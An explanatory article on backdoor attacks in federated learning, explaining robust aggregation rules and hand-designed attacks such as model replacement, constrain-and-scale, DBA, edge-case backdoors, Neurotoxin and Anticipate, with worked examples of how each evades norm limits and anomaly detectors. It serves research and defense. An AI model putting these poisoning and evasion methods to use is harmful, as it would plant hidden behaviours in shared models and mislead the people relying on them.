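# Heuristic backdoor attacks, adaptive attackers and the limits of Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning

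## What are federated learning, robust aggregation and backdoor attacks?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. These parties, called clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the changes into a new version of the shared model, and the process repeats. The name comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which focuses mainly on phones, because what people type and photograph makes good training data but is often too private or too large to upload.

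The server receives a vector of numbers from each client but cannot see the examples behind it, so a client that trained honestly on unusual data can be hard to distinguish from one that made its numbers up. Since about 2017, computer scientists have proposed ways of combining the vectors that limit what a dishonest minority of clients can do to the shared model, and others have looked for vectors that get past these defences. Much of that work concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into the model and that ordinary testing does not reveal.

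### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server sends the current shared model, a vector of parameters $w_t$, to a random subset $S_t$ of the clients. Each chosen client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples. The client then sends the server its client update $\Delta_k$, the difference between its new parameters and $w_t$. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns all the updates of the round into one change to the shared model.

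The usual rule is federated averaging, which weights each update by the amount of data behind it. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write it for a sampled round as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_k}{\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k}$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, a factor that scales the step. With $\eta = 1$, a client with 300 examples and an update of 1.0, and a client with 100 examples and an update of 2.0, the parameter moves by (300 + 200)/400 = 1.25.

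In some papers, clients send their whole local models instead of the differences. This doesn't affect the robust rules that compare clients with one another, because every client started from the same $w_t$ and subtracting it shifts all the vectors by the same amount.

Only a small fraction of clients take part in each round. Sun and colleagues estimate that a realistic phone deployment has at least ten million clients, with 100 to 1,000 of them in each round. Their experiment used handwriting from 3,383 people and sampled 30 of them per round. Each person writes digits in a personal style, so the data is non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. This is normal in federated learning, but it complicates security because most defenses look for updates that differ from the others, and honest updates also differ from one another.

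### What an attacker may want

A Byzantine client is one that may send any update, whether through a fault or malice. The term comes from distributed computing. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) gives stalled processes and biased data samples as ordinary causes of Byzantine behavior.

A malicious client can tamper with its training examples, for instance by changing their labels, and then follow the protocol (data poisoning). It can instead write the update directly (model poisoning). Model poisoning lets the client do more, since it can send any update, including the one the tampered data would have produced.

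An untargeted attack aims to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studies such attacks and gives the example of a firm that wants to make a competitor's model unusable. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen wrong output on inputs with a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be an artificial pattern, such as a small patch of pixels added to a picture, or a natural feature. Sun and colleagues describe a classifier that labels certain green cars as birds but classifies other cars correctly, and a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". In their experiment, the trigger was a person's handwriting. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s from selected writers as 1s, regardless of how it classified other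 writers' 7s.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Sun and colleagues treat "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as the same thing, and *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) uses "availability attack" for what others call an untargeted attack. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks and also covers attacks that try to extract private data from the updates, which are a separate problem.

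An untargeted attack tends to give itself away, because the server can watch the accuracy drop. With a backdoor the server usually does not know which inputs to test. Measuring a backdoor therefore takes two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is

$$\frac{\text{triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

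Suppose a tester has 1,000 ordinary pictures and 200 pictures of the green cars. If the model labels 920 of the ordinary pictures correctly and calls 150 of the green cars birds, its main-task accuracy is 92% and the attack success rate is 75%. Many papers call the second figure "backdoor accuracy". It needs to be compared with the same rate for a model that nobody attacked, which may also mistake a few green cars for birds. The count must also exclude inputs whose true label is already the attacker's chosen output, since a model would often give that output without any attack.

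Attack success rate and main-task accuracy need to be read together, because a defense can lower both. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine clients but useless. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a comparison in which a defense that adds noise on the clients' side cut the attack success rate to 10%, against 14% for a defense that limits the size of updates and adds a little noise, but the first defense also brought main-task accuracy down to 67%. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), size limits and noise strict enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Sun and colleagues found settings where the accuracy loss was close to zero, so the size of the loss depends on the experiment.

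### Rules that limit a dishonest minority

Federated averaging doesn't limit how much one client can change the result. Blanchard and colleagues proved that when updates are combined in a weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client that knows the other updates can make the result equal to any vector it likes. For example, suppose five honest clients send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter, with an average of 1.0, and a sixth client sends −100. With equal weights, the mean becomes −95/6, or about −15.8, which moves the parameter far in the wrong direction. To make the mean exactly 3, the sixth client would send 13.

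A robust aggregation rule is designed to limit the effect of a minority of Byzantine clients. Below, $N$ is the number of updates in the round and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients the server allows for.

**Coordinate-wise median.** The server handles each parameter separately. For parameter $j$ it sorts the $N$ values it received and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two when $N$ is even:

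$$\mathrm{med}(\Delta)_j = \mathrm{median}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{N,j}\}$$

**Trimmed mean.** Again for each parameter separately, the server drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest values and averages the set $U_j$ of those that remain:

$$\mathrm{trmean}(\Delta)_j = \frac{1}{N-2b}\sum_{i\in U_j}\Delta_{i,j}$$

In the example the sorted values are −100, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is the average of 0.9 and 1.0, which is 0.95. The trimmed mean, which drops one value at each end, is the average of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, also 0.95. The bias of the aggregate is the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest updates. Here it is 0.05 for both rules and about 16.8 for the plain mean.

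Both results would still be 0.95 if the attacker had sent 0.8 instead of −100, because it only matters that the attacker's value is at the low end. The attacker therefore gains nothing extra by sending an absurd value, and can cause the same small bias with one that looks like an honest client's.

The trimmed mean also requires the server to guess how many attackers there are, because $b$, the number of values cut at each end, must be at least as high as the number of attackers. If a second attacker joins and also sends −100, the median of the seven values is 0.9, but the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ is −19.2 because one −100 remains after the cut.

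Both rules can lose useful information even when every client is honest. Suppose the five clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.2, where the last has rare but genuine data. The average is 2.0 and the median is 1.0, so a server that uses the median discards most of what the unusual client had to contribute. With non-IID data, many clients are unusual.

**Krum.** Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule that works on whole vectors and picks one of them. For each update the server finds the $N-f-2$ other updates closest to it, a set $\mathcal{N}_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

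$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

The server adopts the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and breaks ties in favour of the client with the lowest identifier. The rule requires $2f+2 < N$. In the example with $f = 1$, each update has three neighbours. The updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06, while 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.14 and −100 scores above 30,000. If the five honest clients are numbered in ascending order of their updates, the server adopts 0.9.

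Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because, as Blanchard and colleagues showed, two attackers working together can defeat a rule that scores each update by its distance to all the others. Suppose one attacker sends −100 and the other sends −15.83, which is then the average of all seven updates. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule selects the second attacker's update, with a total of about 8,500 against more than 10,400 for any honest update. The first attacker gives up its own chance of being selected to move the average to its partner's value. Under Krum with $f = 2$, each update is scored on its three nearest neighbours. The −15.83 update doesn't have three close neighbours, so it scores about 840, against 0.06 for the best honest update.

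**Multi-Krum.** Selecting a single update discards the updates of all the other honest clients. Blanchard and colleagues therefore also describe a version called m-Krum, in which the server repeatedly picks an update by Krum and removes it from the list until it has $m$ updates, then averages them. This requires $N-m > 2f+2$. With 20 clients and $f = 4$, the average can include up to nine updates; with the six clients of the example, it can include only one, which makes it the same as Krum. Another variant saves computation by scoring the updates only once and taking the $m$ with the lowest scores, but they left the proof for this variant open.

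**Bulyan.** *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) identified a weakness in Krum that grows with the size of the model, and proposed Bulyan in response. In a model with a million parameters, two honest updates differ a little on every parameter, and these small differences add up to a large distance. If honest values scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.01, two honest updates are about 14 apart. An update that matches the honest average everywhere except on one parameter, where it is off by 10, or a thousand standard deviations, is about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other.

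Bulyan adds a check on each parameter. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the server first applies Krum repeatedly to select $\theta$ updates, where $\theta \le N-2f$. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages up to $\theta-2f$ values closest to that median. The rule requires $N \ge 4f+3$, so tolerating one attacker needs at least seven clients. With seven, the first stage selects five updates and the second averages three values per parameter. If the five values for a parameter are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median is 1.0, the three closest values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the result is 1.0.

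**Norm clipping.** The server can also leave the average in place and limit the length, or norm, of each update before it goes in. With a bound $M$, each update becomes

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)}$$

The server leaves an update shorter than $M$ unchanged and scales a longer one down to length $M$ without altering its direction. Sun and colleagues write the aggregate as the sum of the clipped updates. If the server averages them instead, as in federated averaging, and $M = 2$, then −100 becomes −2 and the mean of the six updates is 0.5. This is far worse than the median's result, but clipping does limit the attacker's influence. Lowering the bound helps only up to a point. At $M = 1.2$ the mean is 0.63, but at $M = 0.5$ the server also clips every honest update and the mean drops to 0.33.

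Norm clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation than the other rules are. Many federated systems use this cryptographic protocol, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so that the server learns less about any one client. The server therefore cannot sort individual updates or measure the distances between them, as the other rules require. With norm clipping, each client can in principle prove that its update is within the length limit without revealing the update. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that doing this efficiently was still a research problem.

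Theorems bound how far Byzantine clients can push the result of these rules, but the bounds depend heavily on the theorems' assumptions. The theorems alone give little assurance against backdoors, because a model can be close on average to the one honest clients alone would produce and still contain a backdoor.

### What threat models vary

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can do. Published results on the same aggregation rule often disagree because their threat models differ, mostly in a few quantities.

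The first is the fraction of clients that are malicious. Fang and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. Chang and colleagues set the fraction just under the share beyond which each rule has no guarantee, which is half for the median, just under half for Krum and just under a quarter for Bulyan. Sun and colleagues tested 3.3% and 0.33%. The realistic fraction depends on the deployment, since 10% of 20 hospitals is two hospitals, but 10% of ten million phones is a million phones under one attacker's control.

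Because the server samples clients at random, the number of attackers taking part varies from round to round even when the overall fraction of attackers is fixed. If the attacker controls 3.3% of the clients and the server draws 30 a round, one attacker takes part on average, but more than a third of the rounds have none. At 0.33%, nine rounds in ten have none, which gives honest clients time to train the backdoor away. Some experiments instead have one attacker take part at a fixed interval. Sun and colleagues compared the two set-ups and found similar behaviour, with the fixed interval slightly better for the attacker.

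Sampling can also weaken a robust rule, because a small round can contain a far larger share of attackers than the population does. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, attackers make up at least half of the sample in about one round in thirty. None of the rules above can handle that large a share.

The attacker may also know which aggregation rule the server uses, and perhaps its parameters, such as $b$ or $M$. Fang and colleagues note that an operator may publish the rule to earn the clients' trust. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls the server white-box if the clients know the rule and black-box if they do not.

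Attackers also differ in how much they know about the honest updates. A full-information attacker knows the rule, its parameters and all the honest updates of the round before sending its own. Blanchard and colleagues assume such an attacker, since a proof that holds against it also holds against every weaker one. In practice, an attacker does not see the updates from other people's phones. Fang and colleagues also test the full-information case, but say that it has limited applicability and use it as an upper bound on the threat. Their partial-knowledge attacker sees only the data and models on the clients it controls. An attacker with several clients can still estimate what everyone else will send by training honestly on each of its own. Chang and colleagues give their attacker extra data from the honest distribution for this purpose. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the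 clients' data differ.

### Heuristic attacks, adaptive attackers and adaptive defenses

A heuristic attack follows a design and settings that someone chose by hand in advance, and it does not respond to the defense. A crude example is sending an update of −100 in every round. An adaptive attacker chooses updates or triggers based on the defense and the current state of training.

Suppose the server in the running example discards every update longer than $M = 2$. It discards the heuristic attacker's −100 and averages the five honest updates to get 1.0, the same result as without an attack. An adaptive attacker who knows the threshold sends −2, which the server accepts, and the average falls to 0.5. A test with only the heuristic attack would have made the defense look perfect. For this reason, Sun and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the attacker knows $M$ and always stays within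 it. Under that assumption, discarding long updates and clipping them have the same effect.

A defense is also called adaptive if it sets its thresholds or weights from the updates it receives rather than in advance. Chang and colleagues review a family of rules that set weights this way. The server starts with a plain average, measures how far each update is from it, lowers each update's weight exponentially with that distance, and averages again. In the example, the first average is −15.8. The honest updates are about 17 away from it and the attacker's is 84 away, so after one pass the attacker's weight is practically zero and the new average is 0.98.

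"Adaptive" in a paper may thus refer to attacks or defenses, and other labels overlap with these. Zhao and colleagues call an attack "AGR-adaptive" if it is designed against a known aggregation rule (AGR) and "AGR-agnostic" if it uses no such knowledge. In their "dynamic defense", the server picks its rule at random each round. If that choice doesn't depend on the updates received, the defense is unpredictable but not adaptive in the sense used here.

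If a defense sets its limits from the updates it receives, attackers can influence those limits. Suppose the server clips at the median length of the updates it has just received. With only the five honest clients, the bound would be 1.0. The attacker's −100 raises it to 1.05, and a second −100 raises it to 1.1, though the shift is small in this example.

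## How do hand-designed backdoor attacks work?

Data poisoning, the simplest way to plant a backdoor, achieves little in federated learning. With ten equally weighted clients, the server keeps only a tenth of the attacker's change, and honest clients train much of that away in later rounds. In the image experiment of *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, an attacker who only poisoned data needed 20% of the clients to match what a better design achieved with 1%. Researchers published several such designs between 2018 and 2022, each addressing a particular obstacle, such as averaging, a limit on the length of updates, a server that looks for unusual updates, or forgetting after the attacker leaves.

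The designs start from nearly the same objective. The attacker holds ordinary examples $D_{\text{clean}}$ and triggered examples $D_{\text{trig}}$ that carry the chosen wrong label, and looks for a model with a low loss (a measure of error) $\mathcal{L}$ on both:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\ \mathcal{L}(w; D_{\text{clean}}) + \mathcal{L}(w; D_{\text{trig}})$$

The attacker picks the poison ratio, the share of triggered examples in its training data, by hand. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) raised this ratio step by step and found that the attack success rate first rose and then fell. On handwritten digits, however, the attack success rate was 100% when the attacker's batches contained only triggered examples, because the shared model gave the attacker's label to every input. Main-task accuracy was then about 10%.

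### Model replacement

Model replacement, the main proposal of *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, cancels the effect of averaging. The attacker trains a complete backdoored model $w^*$, starting from the current shared model $w_t$, and then works out which update would make the server's average land on $w^*$. Suppose the round has $N$ equally weighted clients and one of them, client $a$, is malicious. Federated averaging gives

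$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{k\neq a}\Delta_k\Big)$$

Setting $w_{t+1}=w^*$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{N}{\eta}\,(w^*-w_t) - \sum_{k\neq a}\Delta_k$$

The attacker doesn't know the honest updates in the last term. As training converges, however, they increasingly cancel one another out, so their sum is close to zero and

$$\Delta_a \approx \frac{N}{\eta}\,(w^*-w_t)$$

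With ten clients and $\eta = 1$, the attacker multiplies the change it wants by ten.

If a parameter is 2.0 in the shared model and 2.5 in the backdoored one, the attacker wants to change it by 0.5. The server averages ten updates, so the attacker sends 5.0. If the nine honest updates cancel out, the parameter becomes exactly 2.5. If each honest client sends 0.02, it becomes 2.518, which is still close. Early in training, each honest client might send 1.0, and the parameter would become 3.4. The approximation therefore works best near convergence. Backdoors inserted late also last longer. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, honest training soon erased backdoors from the very early rounds, while those from after round 1,000 tended to stay.

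The experiments used a factor of 100, even though the image task had only ten clients per round. In that set-up the server divides the sum of the updates by the total number of clients, which was 100, so each round moves the shared model only a tenth of the way to the average of the local models. The attacker has to make up for that as well. (Xie and colleagues print the factor upside down, as $\eta/N$, but the value of 100 in their own experiments agrees with $N/\eta$.)

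A single attacker in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then slowly declined. Accuracy on the main task did not drop. The triggers were natural features, such as a racing stripe on a car, and the experimenters gave only the attacker training pictures with those features.

This design fixes the trigger, the poison ratio and the scale, though an attacker who doesn't know $N$ and $\eta$ can raise the scaling factor from round to round and watch how well the backdoor works. In the word-prediction task, factors well below $N/\eta$ still gave good results, and factors above it did not break the model's accuracy. Scaling hurt accuracy more in image models. Xie and colleagues saw main-task accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, drop to 2.75% in the attack round at a factor of 110. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying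 the malicious weights by 5 and by 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered accuracy. How much scaling helps the attack seems to depend on the task and on how many malicious clients are already pushing the model in the same direction.

### Constrain-and-scale and norm limits

A scaled update is far longer than an honest one, so a server that can inspect individual updates has an easy sign to look for. Constrain-and-scale, from the same 2018 paper, adds a penalty for looking unusual to the attacker's training objective:

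$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the error on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ is the quantity the server's detector measures, for instance the distance from the shared model. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose one candidate model has a classification loss of 0.1 and an anomaly score of 2.0, and another has 0.3 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the totals are 0.29 and 0.32, so training favours the first model, which has the better backdoor. At $\alpha = 0.5$ they are 1.05 and 0.40, so training favours the second, which is less conspicuous. The attacker scales up the result before sending it.

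This makes constrain-and-scale a borderline case of a heuristic attack. The attacker has to know the detector to write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$, so the design accounts for the defense. But a person chooses the penalty and $\alpha$ beforehand, and the method does not revise them if the server changes its detector or threshold.

Against a server that looks only at length, the paper offers a simpler version, train-and-scale. The attacker trains without any penalty and then picks the factor that brings the update exactly to the permitted length $S$:

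$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert w^*-w_t\rVert}$$

If the backdoored model is at a distance of 4 from the shared model and the limit is 20, the factor is 5. With ten clients, the shared model then moves halfway to the backdoored one.

Sun and colleagues' attacker always stays within the server's bound $M$ by applying the limit during training. An attacker who plans to multiply the update by $\gamma$ searches only among models within a distance of $M/\gamma$ from $w_t$. With a bound of 20 and a factor of 10, that distance is 2. The attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which means training as usual and, whenever the model drifts too far from $w_t$, moving it back to the nearest point within the allowed distance. The attack then delivers the whole backdoored model, whereas train-and-scale delivers half of a more distant one. This requires that a model so close to $w_t$ can hold the backdoor.

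### DBA: a trigger in pieces

When an attacker controls several clients and gives them all the same trigger, their updates tend to resemble one another and differ from the honest ones. Some defenses look for this, such as FoolsGold, which lowers the weight of clients that repeatedly send similar updates. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) of Xie and colleagues splits the trigger into pieces and gives one piece to each malicious client. For example, four small bars in the corner of a picture become four local triggers of one bar each. Each malicious client trains the model to give the same chosen label whenever its own bar is present. After aggregation, the attacker uses the complete pattern, which no client has trained on.

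This can work by simple addition. Suppose a rival label needs 1.0 added to its score to overtake the right one, and each bar adds 0.3. One bar is too little to change the answer, but all four add 1.2, which is enough. Xie and colleagues show a handwritten 4 that the backdoored model still reads as a 4 with any single bar, but reads as a 2, the label the attacker chose, with all four.

The design has many settings. The attacker fixes the size of the pieces, the gap between them, their place in the picture, the scale, the poison ratio and the number of rounds between one malicious client's turn and the next. Several of these can ruin the attack. Pieces in the four corners of the picture worked poorly, perhaps because image networks combine neighbouring pixels first. Sending all the scaled updates in the same round also failed. If each of four clients multiplies its change by ten so that it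 can replace the model alone, the sum overshoots about fourfold. (In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, attackers who meet in one round split a single update between them.)

On handwritten digits, 50 rounds after the attack, the split trigger still had a reported attack success rate of 89%, compared with 21% for a single client that trained on the whole pattern. Both attacks altered about the same number of pixels, but the four DBA clients each sent one scaled update, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single client sent only one, in round 18. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having four attackers instead of one, a question raised in the title of *SoK* (2026), a paper on distributed backdoor attacks ("Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?").

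Xie and colleagues found that the choice of trigger affects how quickly a model forgets a backdoor. Using loan records, they built one trigger from features that hardly matter for the prediction and another from features that matter a lot. After 20 rounds, the first still worked on about 86% of the triggered records and the second on none. Honest clients keep adjusting the parts of the model that the main task relies on, so a backdoor survives longer in parts they have little reason to change. The remaining designs all exploit this in some way.

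### Edge-case backdoors

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, apply the idea to the choice of inputs. An edge-case backdoor concerns inputs that are genuine but rare. Formally, each input $x$ in the attacker's set has a probability of at most $p$ under the distribution of the clients' data:

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad\text{for a small } p > 0$$

They exclude $p = 0$ because inputs entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect. In their main example, the attacker labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, the attacker labels 7s from Swedish church records as 1s. These 7s look different from the ones in the main data.

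Rarity protects the backdoor because few honest clients hold examples that would correct it. Suppose each round involves ten clients with 500 pictures each. A kind of picture that makes up one in 1,000 appears with its correct label about five times a round, while one that makes up one in 100,000 appears about once in twenty rounds. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving some of the plane pictures, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack weakened as honest clients received more of them, but it was still fairly strong when they held half.

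Rare inputs also require a smaller change to the model, which matters under a norm limit. For example, suppose a model multiplies two input features by two weights and adds the results. The attacker wants to raise the output by 1 on its own input without changing the output on the ordinary input (1, 0), so it can't change the first weight. It needs to add only 1 to the second weight if its input is (0, 1), but 10 if its input is (1, 0.1), which is much closer to the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for one layer of a neural network, the required change grows as the attacker's inputs come closer to ordinary ones inside the network. They also show that, under mild conditions, a backdoor exists whenever small changes to the inputs can already fool the model. A defense that ruled out all backdoors would therefore also have to prevent small input changes from fooling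 the model, which is a long-standing problem.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* had already measured something similar in its word-prediction task. The attacker needed an update of length 53 to make the model suggest "delicious" after a phrase ending in the very common word "is", but only 27 when the phrase ended in "tastes", which is several hundred times rarer.

Wang and colleagues describe three versions of the attack, which differ in how much control the attacker has. In the weakest, the attacker can only change its data and trains normally on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case examples. Using too few edge-case examples gave poor results, and so did using only edge-case examples. In the second version, the attacker also uses PGD to stay within a distance $\delta$ of the shared model, where $\delta$ is ideally the length of the longest update the server accepts. The third version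 adds model replacement. If the server weights clients by how much data they have, the attacker scales its update by the total number of examples in the round divided by its own number, so it has to know that total. The attacker then shrinks the scaled update if it exceeds $\delta$. All three versions keep the set of edge-case examples and the mixture fixed, and the two stronger ones also fix $\delta$.

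### Neurotoxin

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) addresses forgetting through the choice of which parameters the attacker changes. The paper illustrates the problem using a backdoor that changes a single weight. After the attacker leaves, any honest client that also uses this weight may push it back, and the chance that none has done so shrinks with every round. However, a small number of parameters account for most of the length of honest updates, and the rest hardly move.

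The attacker therefore looks at the shared model's last update, marks the $k$% of parameters that changed most, and leaves them alone. In each training step it sets the gradient to zero for the marked parameters and trains the backdoor into the others. Suppose the last update to five parameters was

$$(0.9,\ -0.005,\ 0.002,\ -0.7,\ 0.001)$$

and the attacker's training calls for the change $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ -0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.1)$. With the two busiest parameters masked, it becomes $(0,\ 0.3,\ -0.2,\ 0,\ 0.1)$. If honest clients go on making the same update, the 0.4 on the fourth parameter would have gone after one round. The 0.3 on the second would still be 0.25 after ten.

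Zhang and colleagues measure durability by lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until the backdoor's accuracy falls below 50%. Their baseline is the same attack without the mask, and the server clips long updates in every experiment. In next-word prediction, a backdoor with a three-word trigger lasted 123 rounds with the mask and 78 without. With a single common word as the trigger, it lasted 122 rounds with the mask and 32 without. Avoiding the parameters that honest clients update should help most in this case, because those clients use such a word all the time. The mask has to stay small because the backdoor gets harder to train as more parameters become unavailable.

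The attacker sets the share $k$ by hand, but the list of masked parameters changes with the last update the attacker has seen. Neurotoxin therefore responds to the state of training only through this list, and it does not account for the aggregation rule.

### Anticipate

Neurotoxin assumes that honest clients will soon change the same parameters as in the last round. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, replace this guess with a simulation. Earlier attacks choose the update that works best immediately. In their attack, called Anticipate, the attacker chooses the update whose backdoor works best over the next $h$ rounds, most of which it expects to miss:

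$$\min_{\Delta_a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big[\mathcal{L}(w_{t+i};D_{\text{trig}})+\mathcal{L}(w_{t+i};D_{\text{clean}})\Big]$$

The attacker predicts the models $w_{t+1},\dots,w_{t+h}$, which all depend on $\Delta_a$. It starts from the current shared model and simulates a round in which the server averages the attacker's update $\Delta_a$ with those of a few simulated honest clients. It then simulates further rounds with honest clients only. Next it calculates how a small change to $\Delta_a$ would alter the error in each simulated round, adjusts the update accordingly, and repeats the process. The attacker can't access other clients' data, so the simulated clients train on random samples of its own ordinary data.

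An attacker who looks ahead may choose to change different parameters, because honest training weakens some changes faster than others. Suppose a unit change to one parameter gives the backdoor a strength of 1.0, but honest training halves that strength every round. A unit change to a second parameter gives a strength of only 0.8, of which honest training removes 5% each round. An attacker who is limited to one unit of change and considers only the immediate strength picks the first parameter. After three rounds, the backdoor's strength would be 0.13, compared with 0.69 if the attacker had picked the second.

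Wen and colleagues tested Anticipate over 2,000 rounds with 20,000 updates, of which 100 were malicious and came at random points in the first 500 rounds. The server limited the length of updates, and the baseline was a model-replacement-style attack scaled to that limit. With non-IID image data, the backdoor's accuracy after the last malicious update averaged 74%, against 48% for the baseline. The gain was much smaller for classifying tweets as positive or negative, at 30% against 27%. A hundred images were enough for a useful simulation of the other clients, but random noise was not. Anticipate also did better than Neurotoxin, but the comparison put Neurotoxin at some disadvantage. A client that takes part at random rarely sees the previous round's update, so Wen and colleagues had to estimate Neurotoxin's mask from the attacker's own data.

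Anticipate is partly heuristic and partly adaptive. Each time the server selects the attacker, the attacker computes a new update from the current model, taking into account what honest clients are likely to do next. But the attacker always looks ahead a fixed number of rounds (nine, three or two, depending on the task) and uses a fixed trigger, whereas some later attackers optimize the trigger during training. The simulation also assumes that the server takes a plain average. Suppose the attacker sends 2.0 for some parameter while nine honest clients send values near zero. The simulation predicts a shift of 0.2, which is right for averaging. A server that uses the median would hardly move the parameter, so every later round of the simulation would start from the wrong model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they built the attack for averaging with a norm limit.

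### What the designs fix in advance

| Choice | What the attacker sets by hand | Designs that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The pattern, phrase or set of rare inputs, and the output it should produce | All; DBA also fixes how to divide it |
| Poison ratio | The share of triggered examples in the attacker's training data | Model replacement, constrain-and-scale, DBA, edge-case backdoors |
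| Scale | The factor that multiplies the update, about $N/\eta$ for full replacement | Model replacement, constrain-and-scale, DBA, edge-case backdoors with replacement |
| Norm bound | The greatest length of update the attacker will send | Train-and-scale, the bounded attack of Sun and colleagues, edge-case backdoors with PGD, Anticipate |
| Masked coordinates | The share of parameters to avoid; the last update determines which ones | Neurotoxin |
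| Planning horizon | The number of future rounds to simulate, all with plain averaging | Anticipate |

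## Why do hand-designed attacks fail against defenses, and when do they succeed?

An attacker who fixes the scale, timing and trigger in advance has to guess how the server will treat the updates and what honest clients will do afterwards. Early experiments tested the guess about scale, because model replacement multiplies the malicious update by roughly $N/\eta$, which makes its norm far larger than that of an honest update.

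### Length limits and the triggers that get past them

Sun and colleagues tested model replacement against norm clipping on their handwriting task, with one attacker among the 30 clients in each round. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2. The attacker multiplied its update by about 30 and kept the result within the clipping bound, so bounds of 10, 5 and 3 limited its backdoored model to distances of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.1 from the shared model. A bound of 3 limited the backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 was too loose.

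The looser bound did work once the server also added a little random noise to each parameter, a combination known as weak differential privacy. Full differential privacy uses the same two steps, but with enough noise to hide any one client's contribution. The attack also weakened when attackers made up less than 1% of the clients, and when the backdoor had to cover more people's handwriting. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of that handwriting, so their training worked against the backdoor.

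This result covered the attacks known in 2019. Sun and colleagues suggested that an attacker who could act in several rounds might find a better strategy under the same bound. A year later, Wang and colleagues introduced edge-case backdoors, which rely on inputs too rare for honest clients to correct.

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on photographs and tweets, with an attacker in one of every ten rounds. The defenses were norm clipping, clipping with noise, Krum, Multi-Krum, and RFA, which approximates the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Attackers who controlled their own training and tuned the length of their updates got the backdoor past all five. Krum even helped them, because when it picks a malicious update, the server adopts that update in full and discards the honest ones, so the attacker replaces the global model without having to scale the update.

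In the weakest version of the attack, the attacker can only change its data. On photographs, this version got past clipping and RFA but usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, because training on the poisoned data produced long updates. On tweets, it also got past Multi-Krum. A hand-designed attack can therefore succeed without responding to the defense during training if its settings happen to suit that defense.

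Some of the defenses' successes came from rejecting anything unusual. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of the same Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker used, and Krum never selected any of those clients. In another test, one honest client out of 90 held 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected that client too, and the shared model classified the WOW planes poorly. Adding enough noise stopped the backdoor but also lowered accuracy, most of all on the Southwest planes.

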